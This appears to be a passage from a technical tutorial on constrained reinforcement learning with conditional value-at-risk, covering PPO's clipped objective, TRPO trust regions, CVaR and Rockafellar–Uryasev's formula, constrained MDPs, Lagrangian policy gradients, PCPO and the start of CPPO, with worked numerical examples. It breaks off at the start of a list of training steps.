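# Constrained policy optimisation with risk constraints: enforcing a CVaR threshold inside proximal policy optimisation

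## Background: PPO, CVaR and constrained learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards for its actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, is the default choice for much of the field, from simulated robots to language models. It adjusts the program's behaviour to raise the average total reward. That average can rise even when a small share of runs goes very badly, and sometimes those runs matter most. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures them by taking the mean outcome over a chosen fraction of worst cases. Some methods, dating back to 2014, still optimise the average but also require CVaR to meet a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists uses for such requirements in investment portfolios, medical treatment, inventory control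 and robot motion.

### Episodes, returns and advantages

Our running example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained it to hop forward in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, and it has been a standard test since. At each time step, the hopper's state is a list of 12 numbers giving the positions and velocities of its parts, and an action is a set of torques on its joints. The reward for a step is the forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, plus a bonus of 1 for staying upright. An episode is one run from a starting position, and it ends early if the hopper falls.

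A policy $\pi$ gives, for every state, a probability distribution over actions. In the work described here the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and learning means changing $\theta$. The return $D$ is the discounted sum of the rewards $r_t$ over one episode, and $J$ is its mean under the policy:

$$D=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t,\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[D]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $D$ differs from one episode to the next because the policy draws its actions at random and starting positions vary. $J$ does not measure that spread. A gait that leans far forward may be faster on average and still cause a fall in one run in twenty.

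The algorithms rely mainly on two more quantities. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the expected return if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual, minus $V(s)$. Suppose the hopper is in mid-air and can expect 50 more units of reward. A torque that swings the foot under the body might raise this to 56, an advantage of +6, and one that kicks the foot backwards might lower it to 30, an advantage of −20.

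### Why step size matters

Policy-gradient methods run the current policy for a while, estimate the advantages $\hat A_t$ of the actions it took, and move $\theta$ along

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over the collected time steps. Actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so.

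The gradient gives the direction of the update but not its size. The improvement from an old policy $\pi$ to a new one $\pi'$ equals exactly the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along episodes run by the *new* policy. Those episodes do not exist yet, so TRPO, the method of the 2015 paper (the name abbreviates its title), uses a surrogate that takes the states from the old policy's episodes and only the action probabilities from the new policy. The surrogate has the same value and gradient as $J$ at the old policy, but it becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one. For example, a hopper that suddenly leans much further forward ends up in postures that the old data don't cover. Such a mistake also compounds, because the worse policy collects the next batch of data.

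Schulman and colleagues proved a lower bound on how well the new policy performs. The true $J$ of the new policy is at least the surrogate minus $C$ times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when they agree. The constant is $C=4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ here is the largest advantage in absolute size. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, $C$ is 39,600, so an algorithm that took the bound literally would hardly move. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate subject to a limit on the *average* KL divergence over the visited states:

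$$\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\le\delta$$

with $\delta=0.01$ in all the paper's experiments. The policies that meet this limit form the trust region, the set within which estimates from current data still deserve belief. (The method of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later put a safety limit inside the same step.) The difference showed on the hopper. A rival method that was the same except for a fixed penalty on the divergence, in place of a fixed limit, never produced a gait that moved forward, while TRPO did.

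### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's limit has a price in complexity: each update needs an approximate solution of a constrained problem, with curvature information and a line search. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the same steadiness from ordinary gradient ascent, with several passes over each batch of data. PPO tracks how much the probability of each sampled action has changed since the data came in,

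$$w_t(\theta)=\frac{\text{probability of action }a_t\text{ in state }s_t\text{ under the new policy }\pi_\theta}{\text{probability of the same action in that state under the old policy}}$$

so that $w_t=1$ at the start of every update, and it maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ with the nearer endpoint. Usually $\epsilon=0.2$ (this is not the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bound).

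If an action has advantage +2 and its probability has risen by half, then $w=1.5$, the unclipped term is $1.5\times2=3.0$ and the clipped term is $1.2\times2=2.4$. The minimum is 2.4 and stays there as $w$ rises further, so this sample stops contributing to the gradient. If an action has advantage −2 and its probability has halved, then $w=0.5$ and the two terms are $0.5\times(-2)=-1.0$ and $0.8\times(-2)=-1.6$. The minimum is −1.6 for every ratio below 0.8, so making the action even less likely does not increase the objective.

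Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the action with advantage −2 has become *more* probable, with $w=1.5$, the terms are −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum is now the unclipped −3.0, which still depends on $w$, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) work through all the cases in *KLip-PPO* and find that clipping removes the gradient only where the ratio has already left the band in the direction that the advantage favours.

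"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017) compared variants of the training objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The variant with a clipping parameter of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The variant with neither averaged −0.39 because training left its policy far worse than random on the half-cheetah task.

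PPO's clip does not enforce a trust region. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-action counterexample. The old policy picks each action with probability ½, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the new policy picks the bad action with probability $p$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, both terms of the clipped objective are constant when $p$ is 0.4 or less, but the KL divergence, $-\tfrac12\log(4p(1-p))$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. It is about 0.02 at $p=0.4$ and about 1.6 at $p=0.01$, some 160 times TRPO's allowance. The clipped objective gives no gradient towards smaller $p$ in this range, but one network sets the probabilities in every state, so gradients from other samples can still move the policy there.

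In practice, mechanisms other than clipping often keep PPO near its old policy. Colletti and Holzinger cite earlier experiments in which auxiliary implementation features, rather than the clip, had this effect. Many current versions also measure the KL divergence during the update and stop when it exceeds a limit, as *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes. The distinction matters for safety constraints because the worst-case guarantees for trust-region methods depend on the size of $\delta$, and clipping alone does not provide a value for $\delta$.

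### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Suppose that ten episodes under one policy bring returns of 100, 95, 90, 88, 85, 80, 78, 70, 20 and −40. The mean is 66.6, and ordinary PPO optimises only this mean. If the tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of outcomes that counts as the bad tail, is 0.2, then the tail is the two worst episodes, and CVaR is their mean, $(20-40)/2=-10$.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the quantile at which the tail begins. Here, any number between 20 and 70 separates the worst fifth from the rest, and conventions differ on which end of that range to report. VaR and CVaR both come from finance, where the outcome is usually a loss and the bad tail is on the high side. A small $\alpha$ means strong aversion to risk, but many papers write $\alpha$ for the complementary share, 0.8 in this case, which often causes confusion.

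Going by the definition, one would have to find VaR first and then average beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this. For returns, their formula becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-D)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\eta$ is a cutoff, and $(\eta-D)^+$ is the amount by which an episode falls short of it. The original is a minimum over losses; putting in $-D$ as the loss turns it into this maximum. For the ten returns:

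| Cutoff η | Sum of shortfalls | Mean shortfall | η − mean shortfall / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | −20 |
| 20 | 60 | 6 | −10 |
| 70 | 50 + 110 = 160 | 16 | −10 |
| 80 | 2 + 10 + 60 + 120 = 192 | 19.2 | −16 |

The maximum is −10, which is CVaR, and every cutoff from 20 to 70 attains it. Raising $\eta$ by one unit adds 1 through the first term and subtracts the share of episodes below $\eta$, divided by $\alpha$, through the second. The expression therefore rises while fewer than a fifth of the episodes lie below the cutoff, stays constant when exactly a fifth do, and falls when more do. The best cutoff is VaR, or any value in an interval of candidates for VaR when the data have a gap. Under Rockafellar and Uryasev's convention, VaR is 70 here.

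The 1999 paper assumed a continuous distribution, but ten separate returns form a discrete one. With VaR at 70, the simple definition of CVaR as "the mean of everything at or beyond VaR" would average three episodes and give 16.7. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions and finite samples, which are what a learning algorithm has. Under this extension, CVaR averages exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, counting part of an episode if necessary. At $\alpha=0.25$ the tail is two and a half episodes, so CVaR is $(-40+20+\tfrac12\cdot70)/2.5=6$, which matches the formula.

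The formula suits learning because it turns a statement about a quantile into an ordinary average, which policy gradients can handle. Also, since CVaR is the maximum of the expression over all cutoffs $\eta$, a badly chosen cutoff can only underestimate it. If the expression meets a floor at even one cutoff, CVaR meets it too, leaving sampling error aside.

### Why CVaR and not VaR or the worst case

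If the worst return in the example changes from −40 to −400, VaR stays the same because the worst fifth still begins at the same point, but CVaR drops from −10 to −190. A VaR constraint limits how often bad episodes happen but not how bad they are, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce catastrophes, as long as they are rare enough.

CVaR is also coherent, meaning that it satisfies a short list of consistency conditions. VaR fails one of these, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two things together not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent machines each have a 4% chance of causing damage of 100. At $\alpha=0.05$ the VaR of each machine's damage is 0, because the chance of damage is below 5%. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the VaR of the total is 100, which exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR is 80 for each machine and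 103.2 for the two together, which is below the sum of 160. Rockafellar and Uryasev also point out that VaR calculated from samples can have many local optima as a function of the decision, so an optimiser can get stuck. Their CVaR expression is convex whenever the loss is convex in the decision. A neural-network policy breaks that condition, so in reinforcement learning the expression remains convex only in $\eta$.

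CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), whose CPPO algorithm is the best-known combination of PPO with a CVaR constraint, argue in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* that methods based on the worst case produce overly pessimistic policies with poor average performance. Such methods also have a statistical problem, because the worst return in a batch depends on one episode and tends to get worse as the batch grows.

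Part of the statistical problem remains, because with 100 episodes and $\alpha=0.05$, the CVaR estimate depends on only five of them. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) make this their main argument against CVaR estimates when the tolerated fraction is very small.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the formal version of the hopper's world: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which marks unsafe states or actions and stays separate from the reward. For the hopper it could be 1 whenever the foot strikes the ground too hard. The sum over an episode is the episode cost $C$; some papers discount it and some do not. The task is to maximise $J(\pi)$ among the policies that keep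 $C$ within bounds, and the bounds can take several forms:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d,\qquad \mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$$

For costs, high values are the bad outcomes, so CVaR is the mean of the *highest* fraction $\alpha$ of costs, and the formula becomes the minimum over $\eta$ of $\eta+\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]/\alpha$.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the limit on expected cost as one of the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to convenience. Expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so a weighted sum of reward and cost is another reward, and Lagrangian methods, which attach an adjustable weight to the constraint, apply directly. An expected-cost limit has the same weakness with costs that ordinary PPO has with returns. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement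 Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason for limiting the CVaR of the episode cost instead.

How the limits come apart is easiest to see in numbers. Here are four made-up policies, with $d=25$ and $\alpha=0.1$:

| Episode costs | Expected cost | Share of episodes above 25 | CVaR | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% cost 10, 20% cost 60 | 20 | 20% | 60 | expected cost only |
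| 90% cost 20, 10% cost 100 | 28 | 10% | 100 | probability only |
| 90% cost 10, 10% cost 100 | 19 | 10% | 100 | expected cost and probability |
| 90% cost 10, 10% cost 24 | 11.4 | 0% | 24 | all three |

No policy could pass on CVaR and fail on either of the others. For the expected cost this is plain, since the mean of the highest tenth cannot be below the mean of everything. For the probability the argument takes two steps. Let $v$ be the VaR of the cost, the smallest number that $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. At the cutoff $\eta=v$ the formula attains its minimum, so

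$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-v)^+\big]\ \ge\ v$$

because the second term cannot be negative. If CVaR is at most $d$, then $v\le d$, and so $\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\mathbb{P}(C>v)\le\alpha$. The third policy in the table shows that the reverse fails: one episode in ten exceeds the limit, which the probability requirement allows, but those episodes cost four times the limit.

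An expected-cost limit can also imply a probability limit if the cost is chosen suitably. If the cost is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected cost, so a ceiling of 0.05 on the expected cost also keeps that probability within 5%. However, the ceiling is stricter than the probability limit. A policy with ten unsafe steps in one episode out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.1 and fails the ceiling, although 99% of its episodes have no unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that an expected-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. Alternatively, the cost can be an indicator that is 1 for every episode whose total exceeds $d$ and 0 for the rest, so that its expectation is exactly the probability of exceeding $d$.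 Tangri and Calliess object that this signal is very sparse, because an episode whose total is just below $d$ gets the same cost as one whose total is far below it.

### Constraining or maximising, and returns or costs

CVaR can also be the objective itself. Ying and colleagues separate earlier papers that optimise CVaR from those that constrain it, and the two approaches can select quite different policies. For example, the ten-return policy has a mean of 66.6 and a CVaR of −10, a second policy returns 30 every time, and a third has eight returns of 70, one of 10 and one of 0, which give a mean of 57 and a CVaR of 5. Maximising the mean selects the first policy. Maximising CVaR selects the second, because returns above the tail do not count. Maximising the mean subject to a CVaR floor of 0 selects the third. Constrained optimisation enforces only as much safety as the threshold requires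 and otherwise maximises the mean. The difficulty is then choosing the threshold, since a floor of 40 would exclude all three policies.

The constraint can apply to either signal. CPPO places a floor $\beta$ on the CVaR of the reward return, with no separate cost:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D)\ge\beta$$

*Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also constrains the CVaR of rewards and notes that the CVaR of an additional cost $C$ could be constrained too. Methods that constrain the cost keep $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$.

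A floor on returns and a limit on costs share a formula, but they are not interchangeable. A floor on returns catches only harm that lowers the reward. A hopper that falls early loses the reward it would have collected later, so falls do show up as low returns. But a hopper that hammers its foot into the ground at every landing may still have excellent returns, and catching that takes a cost on hard landings. When speed and danger both count toward the return, a fast stretch can also offset a dangerous moment in the same episode. Early in training, an untrained hopper falls over at once and violates almost any useful floor on returns simply because it is bad at the task. It may satisfy a cost limit from the first episode, because a robot lying on the ground has no hard landings. Keeping the constraint satisfied throughout training can therefore be much harder with a floor on returns than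 with a cost limit.

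## The first CVaR-constrained policy gradients: Lagrangian relaxation

A policy gradient increases the mean return, and a CVaR constraint also requires CVaR to stay above a threshold. Lagrangian relaxation adds this constraint to the objective as a penalty whose weight changes during training. Prashanth (2014), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, and Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, developed the first policy gradients of this kind (MDP stands for Markov decision process). Borkar and Jain had proposed a CVaR-constrained algorithm in 2010, but Prashanth notes that it needed a strong assumption about the form of the costs.

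The papers differ in what they constrain. Chow and Ghavamzadeh limit the CVaR of the same loss whose mean they minimise, which amounts to a floor on the CVaR of returns. Prashanth limits the CVaR of a separate cost. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), a longer paper that generalises the 2014 results, also limits the CVaR of a separate cost. All three papers minimise costs and use α for 1 minus the tail fraction. The formulas below instead use returns, with a floor β on their CVaR, and α is the tail fraction itself.

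### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

By the CVaR formula, a policy meets the floor exactly when at least one cutoff η satisfies

$$\beta-\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-D)^+\big]\le 0$$

The left side is the violation at cutoff η: positive when the policy misses the floor, negative when there is slack. Multiplying it by a weight λ ≥ 0 and adding it to −J gives the Lagrangian,

$$L(\eta,\theta,\lambda)=-J(\theta)+\lambda\Big(\beta-\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-D)^+\big]\Big)$$

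The algorithm searches for a saddle point of $L$ by changing η and θ to lower $L$ and changing λ to raise it. At a saddle point, no change in η or θ lowers $L$ and no change in λ raises it. The constraint must hold there, because otherwise a larger λ would raise $L$. If the constraint is slack, λ must be 0, because otherwise a smaller λ would raise $L$.

The three gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\eta}=\lambda\Big(\frac{\mathbb{P}(D\le\eta)}{\alpha}-1\Big)$$

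$$\nabla_\theta L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(D-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\eta-D)^+\Big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda}=\beta-\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-D)^+\big]$$

The first one tracks VaR by raising the cutoff when the share of episodes that end at or below it is less than α, and lowering it when the share is greater. Prashanth's algorithm does this one episode at a time. At α = 0.2, an episode that ends at or below the cutoff lowers it by four small units and any other episode raises it by one, so the cutoff settles where one episode in five ends at or below it.

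The second is an ordinary policy gradient with altered returns. An episode whose return $D$ is above the cutoff keeps that return, and an episode below it has a further λ/α subtracted for every unit of shortfall. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they do not appear in the gradient, and the algorithm needs no model of the robot or its surroundings.

The third gradient is the violation, so the multiplier grows in proportion to the violation and shrinks in proportion to the slack, but it never goes below 0.

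The first formula has λ as a factor, so while λ is 0, the cutoff in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm does not move, even though the policy keeps changing. Prashanth leaves the factor out, so the cutoff keeps tracking VaR when the constraint is slack.

### One update on the ten returns

This example uses the ten returns from before, with α = 0.2, a floor of β = 0, a cutoff of η = 20 and a multiplier of λ = 0.5. Two of the returns, 20 and −40, are at or below the cutoff. That fraction is exactly α, so the gradient in η is 0 and the cutoff does not change.

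The mean shortfall is 6, so the violation is 0 − 20 + 6/0.2 = 10, which is the gap between the CVaR of −10 and the floor of 0. With a step size of 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

The policy update subtracts λ/α = 2.5 from an episode's return for each unit of shortfall. The worst episode falls short by 60, so its return counts as −40 − 150 = −190. The other nine keep their returns. The expected gradient depends on how far each episode's return lies from the average, and for the worst episode that distance grows from 106.6 to 241.6. The actions that led to it therefore lose probability more than twice as fast. If the next batch had the same returns, the new λ of 0.6 would make that episode count as −220.

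Other cutoffs give other results:

| Cutoff η | Violation | Worst episode counts as | Second-worst counts as | Next move of η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −140 | 20 | up |
| 20 | 10 | −190 | 20 | none |
| 50 | 10 | −265 | −55 | none |
| 80 | 16 | −340 | −130 | down |

Any cutoff below 20 or above 70 overstates the violation, so, apart from sampling error, a poorly tuned cutoff can make the multiplier rise too fast but not too slowly. The rows for 20 and 50 show the same violation but different penalties for the two worst episodes.

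### Why the step sizes differ

The cutoff, the policy and the multiplier all change at once, and each gradient is only meaningful if the other two quantities are roughly right. For instance, the measured constraint violation is wrong if the cutoff is wrong. Chow and colleagues handle this with three step sizes that shrink at different rates. The cutoff takes the largest steps, the policy smaller ones and the multiplier the smallest, and the ratio of each step size to the next larger one goes to 0 as training continues. Each step size must also shrink slowly enough that the steps sum to infinity, so that they can cover any distance, and fast enough that their squares have a finite sum, so that noise averages out.

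At update $k$, step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$ for the cutoff, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier would work. After a million updates, the cutoff's step is about 16 times the policy's, which is about 16 times the multiplier's.

The convergence proof uses this separation to treat one quantity at a time:

1. From the cutoff's point of view, the policy and λ barely move. $L$ is convex in η, so the cutoff reaches the best value for the current policy, which is VaR.
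2. The policy then has a correct cutoff and a nearly constant λ, and it descends to a local minimum of $L$.
3. The multiplier changes so slowly that the policy has already settled for each value of λ. Its gradient is the violation of that settled policy, and λ climbs until the violation is gone or, if there is slack, falls to 0.

The updates converge with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. It also needs an upper limit on λ, which the algorithm doubles if λ settles at it. The hopper's states and torques are continuous, so the theorem does not cover it. Ying and colleagues later ran a deep-network version, PG-CMDP, on such robots as a baseline for CPPO, and it performed poorly.

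Prashanth's main algorithm has a fourth update speed because it keeps a running estimate of CVaR as well as the cutoff. A second version replaces the running estimates with batches of episodes, which must keep growing during training because a fixed batch size would permanently bias the CVaR estimate and the gradients. Since a small tail fraction leaves few useful episodes, Prashanth also proposes importance sampling, which samples bad episodes more often and then corrects for the oversampling. The exact correction requires the environment's transition probabilities, so the paper uses the policy's probabilities instead, without proving that this works. The paper outlines the convergence argument for the main algorithms and contains no experiments.

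### Local solutions in practice

The second step of the proof makes the guarantee local, because $L$ is not convex in θ and gradient descent stops at any policy that small changes cannot improve. A global guarantee is probably unrealistic. Prashanth cites a proof that finding the best policy is intractable even when the risk measure is variance, and regards CVaR as the harder case.

The effect is visible in an experiment by Chow and colleagues, in which a buyer decides when to purchase a good whose price doubles or halves at every step. The mean of the worst 5% of total costs must not exceed 3. They also tested actor-critic algorithms, which learn a value function (the critic) and update the policy after every step instead of after whole episodes.

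| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR of cost (limit 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, cutoff updated at every step | 1.326 | 2.145 |

Both unconstrained policies break the CVaR limit of 3, while all three constrained policies meet it with a lot to spare. This slack raises the mean cost. The constrained policy gradient reached a CVaR of 2, but its mean cost was 70% higher than that of its unconstrained counterpart. The best actor-critic policy also met the limit, at a mean cost a third lower than the constrained policy gradient's, so a much better solution existed. Chow and colleagues attribute the slack to local optimality and note that earlier constrained algorithms had the same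 problem. They suggest combining the learned policy with the unconstrained one until the constraint is tight.

The policy gradient also used 500,000 episodes per update. Hopper episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so an update of that size on the hopper could take 500 million steps.

Their second experiment is harder to interpret. In a simulator trained on data from a company's website, the policy chooses advertisements for a user over 15 visits. The return is the discounted number of clicks, and CVaR must be at least 0.12, with a stated tail fraction of 5%. The constrained policy gradient reached a CVaR of 0.126, against 0.037 without the constraint, while the mean fell from 0.396 to 0.287. These numbers can't describe the worst 5% of users. With the discount used, any click is worth at least 0.75, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at least six users in ten never click, and the worst 5% must average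 exactly 0. The figures make sense as the mean of the lowest 95%, which would reflect the common confusion between α and 1 − α. On that reading, the experiment shows that the algorithm can enforce a constraint, but it has little to do with rare bad outcomes.

### Why the policy needs a running total

An ordinary policy chooses actions from the current state alone. This is enough to maximise the mean return, because rewards already collected are the same whatever happens next. Those rewards matter under a CVaR constraint because they determine how close the episode is to the cutoff.

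Suppose the hopper reaches the same state in two episodes, having collected a reward of 100 in one and 0 in the other, without discounting. From there, a cautious gait yields 20 for certain. A fast gait yields 50 with probability 0.8 and −40 with probability 0.2, a mean of 32. As before, the cutoff is 20 and each unit of shortfall is penalised by 2.5.

If the hopper has already collected 100, the bad outcome leaves a return of 60, well above the cutoff, so there is no penalty and the fast gait is better by 132 to 120. If it has collected nothing, the bad outcome leaves −40, a shortfall of 60, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 2.5 × 60 = 30. The fast gait is then worth 2 and the cautious one 20. The best gait therefore depends on the return already collected, which a policy cannot take into account if its only input is the hopper's posture.

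Chow and Ghavamzadeh draw on a result by Bäuerle and Ott, who showed that an optimal policy does not need the full history. The time step, the current state and the discounted sum so far are enough. The repair is to add one number $s$ to the state. It starts at η and changes with each reward $r_t$:

$$s_0=\eta,\qquad s_{t+1}=\frac{s_t-r_t}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, $s$ is the reward still needed to reach the cutoff, which is −80 in the first episode above and 20 in the second. Dividing by γ keeps $s$ in the units of the current step. If $s$ is positive when the episode ends, the algorithm adds a final penalty of $(\lambda/\alpha)\,s$. Discounted back to the start, this equals the penalty on $(\eta-D)^+$ in the Lagrangian. For fixed η and λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state and a final penalty, so value functions and the usual actor-critic methods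 apply.

In the 2015 paper, the actor-critic policies take the running total $s$ as an input, while the episode-based policy gradient uses policies that take only the original state. The policy gradient's convergence theorem therefore guarantees a local optimum only among policies without the running total, and the best of those can be worse than the best policy overall. The actor-critic theorem assumes that the critic's error vanishes and that training samples come from a discounted distribution over states, which simply running the policy does not produce. Chow and colleagues leave more realistic sampling to future work.

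### Overshoot, and a penalty that acts earlier

The convergence theorem describes where training ends up, but it does not bound how often or by how much the policy violates the constraint during training. Violations are likely because the multiplier starts to rise only after one has occurred.

The pattern appears in a made-up example with one parameter, where each extra unit of forward lean adds 1 to the hopper's mean return and 1 to the violation. The gradient step for the lean is then proportional to 1 − λ, so the return and the penalty cancel at λ = 1. Training starts with a slack of 2 and λ = 0. The lean and the multiplier are updated at the same time, with step sizes of 2 and 0.1.

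| Update | Violation (negative = slack) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 9 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13 | −12.6 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 0 |

The policy violates the constraint for seven updates in a row. λ rises throughout and reaches three times its balanced value just as the violation ends, so it pushes the policy far into the safe region. The slack then drives λ back to 0, and the cycle starts again. A real objective has curvature that can damp the cycle, unlike this one, but the delay is the same in both.

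Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, make this delay their main objection to Lagrangian methods. They also object that these methods have no barrier near the limit, and show a graph where the penalty is 0 whenever the constraint holds. The graph is accurate only while λ is 0. In the example, the constraint holds at update 10 with a slack of 6, but λ is still 2.8. From update 14 to update 19, however, λ is 0 and the lean grows towards the limit at full speed.

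Their method, PCPO, makes the penalty depend on the present distance to the limit instead of on past violations. Its constraint is on the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$, and not on CVaR. With $g$ for the expected cost minus $d$, so that $g$ is negative inside the limit, the penalty is

$$\varphi_\tau(g)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2mm] \tau g-\dfrac{1}{\tau}\log\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}+\dfrac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

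The slope of this curve acts as λ. Inside the limit, it equals 1/(τ × slack), up to a maximum of τ. With τ = 20, the default, a slack of 1 gives a slope of 0.05, a slack of 0.1 gives 0.5 and a slack of 0.01 gives 5. The second line of the formula keeps the penalty finite if the policy crosses the limit, where a plain logarithm would be undefined. How early the penalty takes effect depends on the units of the cost, since a slack of 0.1 may be large in one task and negligible in another. PCPO also adds a bonus for exploration near the limit and keeps its updates within a trust region.

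Yang and colleagues compared it with TRPO plus a Lagrange multiplier on four simulated robots with speed limits. Each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over six training runs.

| Robot (cost limit) | TRPO with multiplier: return | Cost | PCPO: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1307 ± 164 | 259 ± 40 | 1342 ± 59 | 239 ± 3 |
| Walker (333) | 2785 ± 543 | 295 ± 61 | 3572 ± 271 | 313 ± 18 |
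| Ant (465) | 3444 ± 374 | 467 ± 110 | 3752 ± 228 | 449 ± 8 |
| Half-cheetah (450) | 3303 ± 1634 | 515 ± 294 | 3747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |

PCPO's average cost was below the limit on all four robots, and its costs varied much less between runs. It is less clear that the early penalty caused this. IPO, an older method with a logarithmic barrier, exceeded the limit on three of the four robots in the same test, so a barrier does not guarantee that the limit holds. A multiplier also does not have to swing widely. APPO, a Lagrangian method designed to oscillate less, ended within 1% of every limit with intervals of ±4 to ±8, though its returns were lower than PCPO's.

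PCPO's margin also shrank when Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the trained policies on ten new random seeds in the preprint version. Its average cost was slightly above the limit on the hopper (252.5) and the ant (465.9). The preprint also includes a proof that PCPO accumulates fewer violations than Lagrangian methods and that the gap grows without limit. The researchers compare lower bounds on how much each method improves per update and infer that the method with the higher bound has lower costs. That does not follow, because a lower bound on improvement does not determine either method's actual cost, so the case for acting early rests on the experiments.

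The formula for $\varphi_\tau$ allows $g$ to be the CVaR violation, but these experiments do not test this choice. Noise would be a bigger problem with CVaR. The weight rises tenfold when the slack falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and an estimate based on a handful of tail episodes can easily change by more than 0.09 between batches.

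## CPPO (2022): a CVaR constraint added to PPO

CPPO (CVaR-Proximal-Policy-Optimization) replaces the reward part of the policy gradient in the 2014 Lagrangian method with PPO's clipped objective. Ying and colleagues kept the cutoff η, the multiplier λ and the floor β on the CVaR of returns. They left out the running total, so the policy and the value network receive only the ordinary state as input. They also vary the floor during training, which changes what the constraint means.

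### One epoch of training

An epoch here is one round of collecting data and updating. It has seven steps:

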